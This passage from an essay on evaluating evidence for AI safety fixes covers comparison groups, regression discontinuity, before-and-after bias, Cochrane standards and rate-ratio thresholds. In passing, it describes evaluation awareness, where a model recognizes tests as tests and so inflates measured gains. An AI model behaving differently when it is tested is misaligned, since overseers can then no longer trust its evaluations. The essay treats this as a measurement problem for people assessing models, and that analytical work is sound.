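The successful studies usually had a comparison group from the same area, measured in the same way, whose outcomes had been similar before the intervention. Matching people only on characteristics such as age, sex and race consistently failed. A company choosing a comparison region for a new filter should therefore prioritize a similar record of harmful conversations over a similar population.

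It also helped to know why some people got the treatment and others didn't. In one study, people chose coaching in either mathematics or vocabulary. Most of the bias disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much each person liked or feared mathematics.

AI companies often know exactly why some accounts received a safeguard and others didn't, because their own software makes the choice. Suppose a company adds extra safeguards to every account with a risk score of 70 or more. Accounts at 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so a jump in the outcome at 70 is good evidence of an effect. This design, called *regression discontinuity*, matched the trial's results well in all three studies that tested it. It shows the effect only near the cutoff, though, and the safeguards might work differently on accounts that score 95.

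Even a poor comparison can show the right direction of an effect. When researchers pooled data on smaller school classes, the randomized trials showed a gain of 12.7 percentile points and the nonrandomized comparisons showed 17.8. Both results support smaller classes, but a school system deciding between smaller classes and another use of the money would want the estimate from the trials.

In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2025) reanalyzed LaLonde's data with modern techniques. They used a subset of the men with two years of earlier earnings data, for which the trial's estimate was $1,794. A raw comparison with men from one national survey gave −$8,497, because the survey men were much better off to begin with. Every method that adjusted for these differences gave a positive estimate, and several came close to the trial's.

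That success was partly luck. With a second survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Restricting both surveys to men who resembled the trainees made the methods agree better with each other. But with the second survey they agreed on a negative effect, while the trial's estimate for the same kind of men was $306. The samples were too small to rule out chance. As a check, Imbens and Xu also used the methods to estimate the effect on earnings in 1975, before the program began. The answer should have been zero, but every method gave a large negative number with both surveys. Imbens and Xu warn that the good match with the first survey may have given researchers false confidence.

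Long records from before the intervention seem to help most. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* pools 12 studies of time series that had a comparison group, like Glass's analysis of Connecticut and its neighbors. The average error was close to zero, and all but one of the estimates fell within 0.10 standard deviations of a more reliable benchmark, usually a randomized trial. Those are good results, although an error of 0.10 would still be serious if the true effect were only 0.15.

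### How large the error is without a comparison group

Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, measured the error of simple before-and-after comparisons. They collected 49 environmental datasets with measurements from before and after some change, at both affected and unaffected sites. They then discarded parts of the data to imitate weaker designs, for instance dropping the unaffected sites to leave a simple before-and-after comparison.

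In the randomized datasets, the bias of the before-and-after estimates had a standard deviation of 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the true effects on the same scale, so the typical bias was as large as the typical effect. For a randomized comparison made only afterward, the standard deviation of the bias was 0.005. The two designs gave estimates with opposite signs for 47% of the outcomes, though both results were statistically significant in only 7%.

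These numbers probably don't carry over to AI, because wildlife populations rise and fall with the weather, while a saved model stays the same. Christie and colleagues also caution that they didn't search for datasets systematically and that their model assumes the biases average out to zero. But the ranking is what theory predicts, and user reports and incident counts fluctuate much as wildlife populations do.

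A reader can allow for this kind of error by widening the interval. If the design typically errs by an amount B and the published standard error is s, a more honest standard error is

√(s² + B²)

Suppose harmful responses fall by 15 percentage points after an intervention, with a standard error of 2 points. The usual 95% interval is 11 to 19. If uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons are typically off by 10 points, the interval widens to −5 to 35. A larger sample would reduce the standard error but not the 10-point error.

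### What evidence reviewers accept

EPOC, a group within the medical evidence organization Cochrane, reviews studies of changes to health services. Its reviewers face much the same problem as readers of AI safety claims, because hospitals often change a procedure everywhere at once. EPOC's *What study designs can be considered for inclusion in an EPOC review* (2017) says that including uncontrolled before-and-after studies is "strongly discouraged", because attributing cause from them is difficult or impossible.

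Cochrane EPOC accepts an interrupted time series if the intervention has a clear date and the series has at least three measurements before it and three after. Its *Suggested risk of bias criteria for EPOC reviews* adds that reviewers should exclude a series whose authors ignored the trend and simply compared the two periods, unless someone can reanalyze the data. Three measurements are very few, so a study that meets this minimum may still be weak.

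Controlled before-and-after studies should have at least two treated and two untreated sites, because otherwise the peculiarities of one site could account for the result. Data should be collected at the same times and in the same way at all sites.

Some of the AI evidence would not meet these rules. OpenAI's traffic figures for October 2025 compare one period before with one after. The main analysis of Change.org's writing tool used only Australia as a comparison. The study of Google's search warning does have enough sites.

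Christie and colleagues would keep studies with weaker designs, giving them less weight the more biased they are likely to be. Only 23% of the conservation studies they counted, and 36% of the social science ones, were randomized or had both a control group and measurements from before the intervention. Their approach seems better for AI safety than strict exclusion, which would leave very few studies.

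Cochrane's general handbook also advises reviewers to look at a study's specific features instead of its label. Rerunning an old checkpoint beside a new one and comparing last month's user reports with this month's are both before-and-after comparisons, but the first is far stronger.

### When the effect is too large to doubt

Doctors never needed a randomized trial to learn that stitches close large wounds. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to say what such cases have in common. They compare the speed or frequency of improvement with and without treatment:

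rate ratio = rate with treatment / rate without treatment

Their first example is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blows into the child's mouth while someone holds the other nostril closed, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed there through 720 ten-second periods. Counting half a success in those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 1 / (0.5/720), or 1,440. The same calculation gives a ratio of 80 for a birthmark that hasn't changed in ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment.

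Both conditions were stable, so the past was a reliable guide to what would have happened without treatment. Heartburn comes and goes, which makes a simple comparison riskier, but one operation for it reduced the share of patients with abnormal test results from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20. Glasziou and colleagues accept that the operation works, though they would still want a trial to find out whether it works better than drugs.

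Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting an effect without randomization if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of such a difference arising by chance is below 0.01. Simulations suggest that outside factors would have to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. Hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, two treatments for which nonrandomized evidence misled doctors, had ratios of only about 2. Glasziou and colleagues present the threshold as a rule of thumb and call for more research on it.

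Most of the before-and-after results in earlier sections fall far short. The ratio is 1.6 for the Camden patients' admissions and 1.5 for serious accidents at British speed cameras.

A simple comparison is more convincing when the intervention has a known mechanism. It is also more convincing when the problem returns after the intervention is removed. Developers can often check for this reversal on a private copy of the system, so that no user loses protection.

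### A filter and a change of disposition

Suppose a chatbot reveals a customer's access code whenever someone sends a particular prompt. The company adds a filter that deletes that exact code. Before the change, all 200 attempts reveal the code, and afterward none do.

The ratio is 400 if we count the zero failures as half a failure. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, the remaining failure rate is below 2%, so the ratio is still above 50. A control group would add nothing, because the baseline was stable, the change was immediate, and engineers can see in the program why the filter works. If they turn the filter off on a test copy, the code reappears.

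However, we can conclude only that the filter blocks this code in this form. The model might still reveal it backward or with a space between the digits.

Suppose a company trains a model to be less willing to deceive people. How often a model deceives varies with the situation, the prompt and the training run, and nobody can find the mechanism by reading the program. Rerunning the old checkpoint can't separate the effect of this training from the effects of everything else that changed.

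A large ratio doesn't solve these problems. OpenAI's own tests of its October 2025 update showed ratios of about 10 for mental health and 21 for emotional reliance, but its estimates from production traffic showed only about 3 and 5. The update therefore roughly meets the threshold on tests but misses it among users, where outside events are a much greater concern.

Selection can produce a ratio above 10 when nothing has improved. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts, the old model had 480 original failures, and an equally safe model would be expected to have about 23. That gives a ratio of 21, and the probability of such a large difference arising by chance is far below 0.01. Evaluation awareness can also produce such a ratio if the new model recognizes nearly every test as a test and the old one hardly any. The threshold of 10 protects against outside influences on a fairly measured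 outcome, but not against distorted measurement.

### The risk of accepting too much

A real and dramatic effect may also be limited to the conditions in which it was measured. Sulphonamides, an early class of antibacterial drugs, greatly improved survival from infections after childbirth. Glasziou and colleagues note that the drugs' effect was not dramatic in other conditions, where doctors needed controlled trials to tell a moderate benefit from none. Similarly, Anthropic's honeypot training showed a large gain on closely related tests but none on a broader audit.

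A mistaken belief that a fix works can also displace a better fix. Suppose a product has 1,000 harmful conversations a month. Fix A would prevent 10% of them and fix B 50%. The company launches A after an unusually bad month, sees a 40% fall, and reassigns the engineers who were working on B. If it takes six months to notice the mistake, there will be 400 more harmful conversations a month than with B, or 2,400 in total. A company can just as easily make the opposite error. If it launches a good fix while harm is rising, it may see no improvement and abandon the fix.

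### Choosing the evidence for the decision

The table shows which rival explanations each design rules out. "If shared" means the design rules out an explanation only if the rival cause affects both groups, or both outcomes, equally.

| Design | Trend | Other events | Regression to the mean | Instrument change | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled before-and-after comparison | No | No | No | No | All of these, unless the effect is huge and immediate |
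| Old checkpoint rerun on the same cases | Outside trends only | Yes | Only the part due to luck | Yes | Which change to the model mattered; test recognition |
| Control model trained without the intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Variation between training runs; behavior in real use |
| Interrupted time series | If the projected shape is right | No | With a long baseline | No | Another change at the same time |
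| Difference-in-differences | If shared | If shared | If shared | If shared | Parallel trends; spillovers |
| Comparison outcome | If shared | If shared | If shared | If shared | Whether the intervention affected it too |
| Time series with a comparison group | Mostly | If shared | With a long baseline | If shared | Events that affect only one group |
| Regression discontinuity | Near the cutoff | Near the cutoff | Near the cutoff | Near the cutoff | Effects far from the cutoff |
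| Randomized rollout | Yes | Yes | Yes | If detection is equal | Rare harms; spillovers |

None of these designs removes chance, which takes larger samples or more training runs.

How much evidence a company needs depends on what it would lose by being wrong. Let p be the probability that the intervention works well enough, b the gain from acting if it does, and c the loss from acting if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when

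p > c / (b + c)

For an *urgent, reversible fix*, c is usually small. If the company would lose a tenth as much from a useless filter as it would gain from a working one, it should act whenever the probability that the filter works is above about 9%. Either a before-and-after comparison or a good reason to expect the filter to work is enough for that. The company should still save the old checkpoint and the weekly counts, set a date to review the filter, and keep working on the alternatives until then.

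A *public claim of success* needs evidence that matches its wording. A developer can say that a new model failed 7% of a set of tests and the old one 73% if it runs both on the same cases with the same grader and explains how it chose the cases. It needs a randomized rollout or a convincing comparison group to say that an update reduced harm among users by 65%. A false claim is more harmful than it may seem because customers, regulators and other developers may rely on it and stop looking for something better.

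*Permission to deploy a more dangerous system* requires the strongest evidence. If a mistaken deployment would do 100 times as much harm as a successful one would do good, p has to exceed 99%. A before-and-after comparison can't justify that much confidence in a general disposition, however large the drop. The developer needs control models from several training runs, tests unlike the training data, attackers who adapt, and checks on whether the model recognizes the tests. It should also base the decision on the pessimistic end of the interval.

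A percentage reduction isn't enough to show that a new system is safe. If safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests but each success does 50 times as much harm as before, total harm rises to two and a half times its old level. A randomized rollout can't settle whether the safeguards are adequate, because nobody can wait to count catastrophes in two groups. Results from an earlier system may not carry over, especially if that system was safe mainly because it couldn't do much, as METR's reviewers suspected of Anthropic's models. A developer without direct evidence on the new system should limit what the system can do and reach, so that safety doesn't depend on safeguards whose effect nobody has measured.
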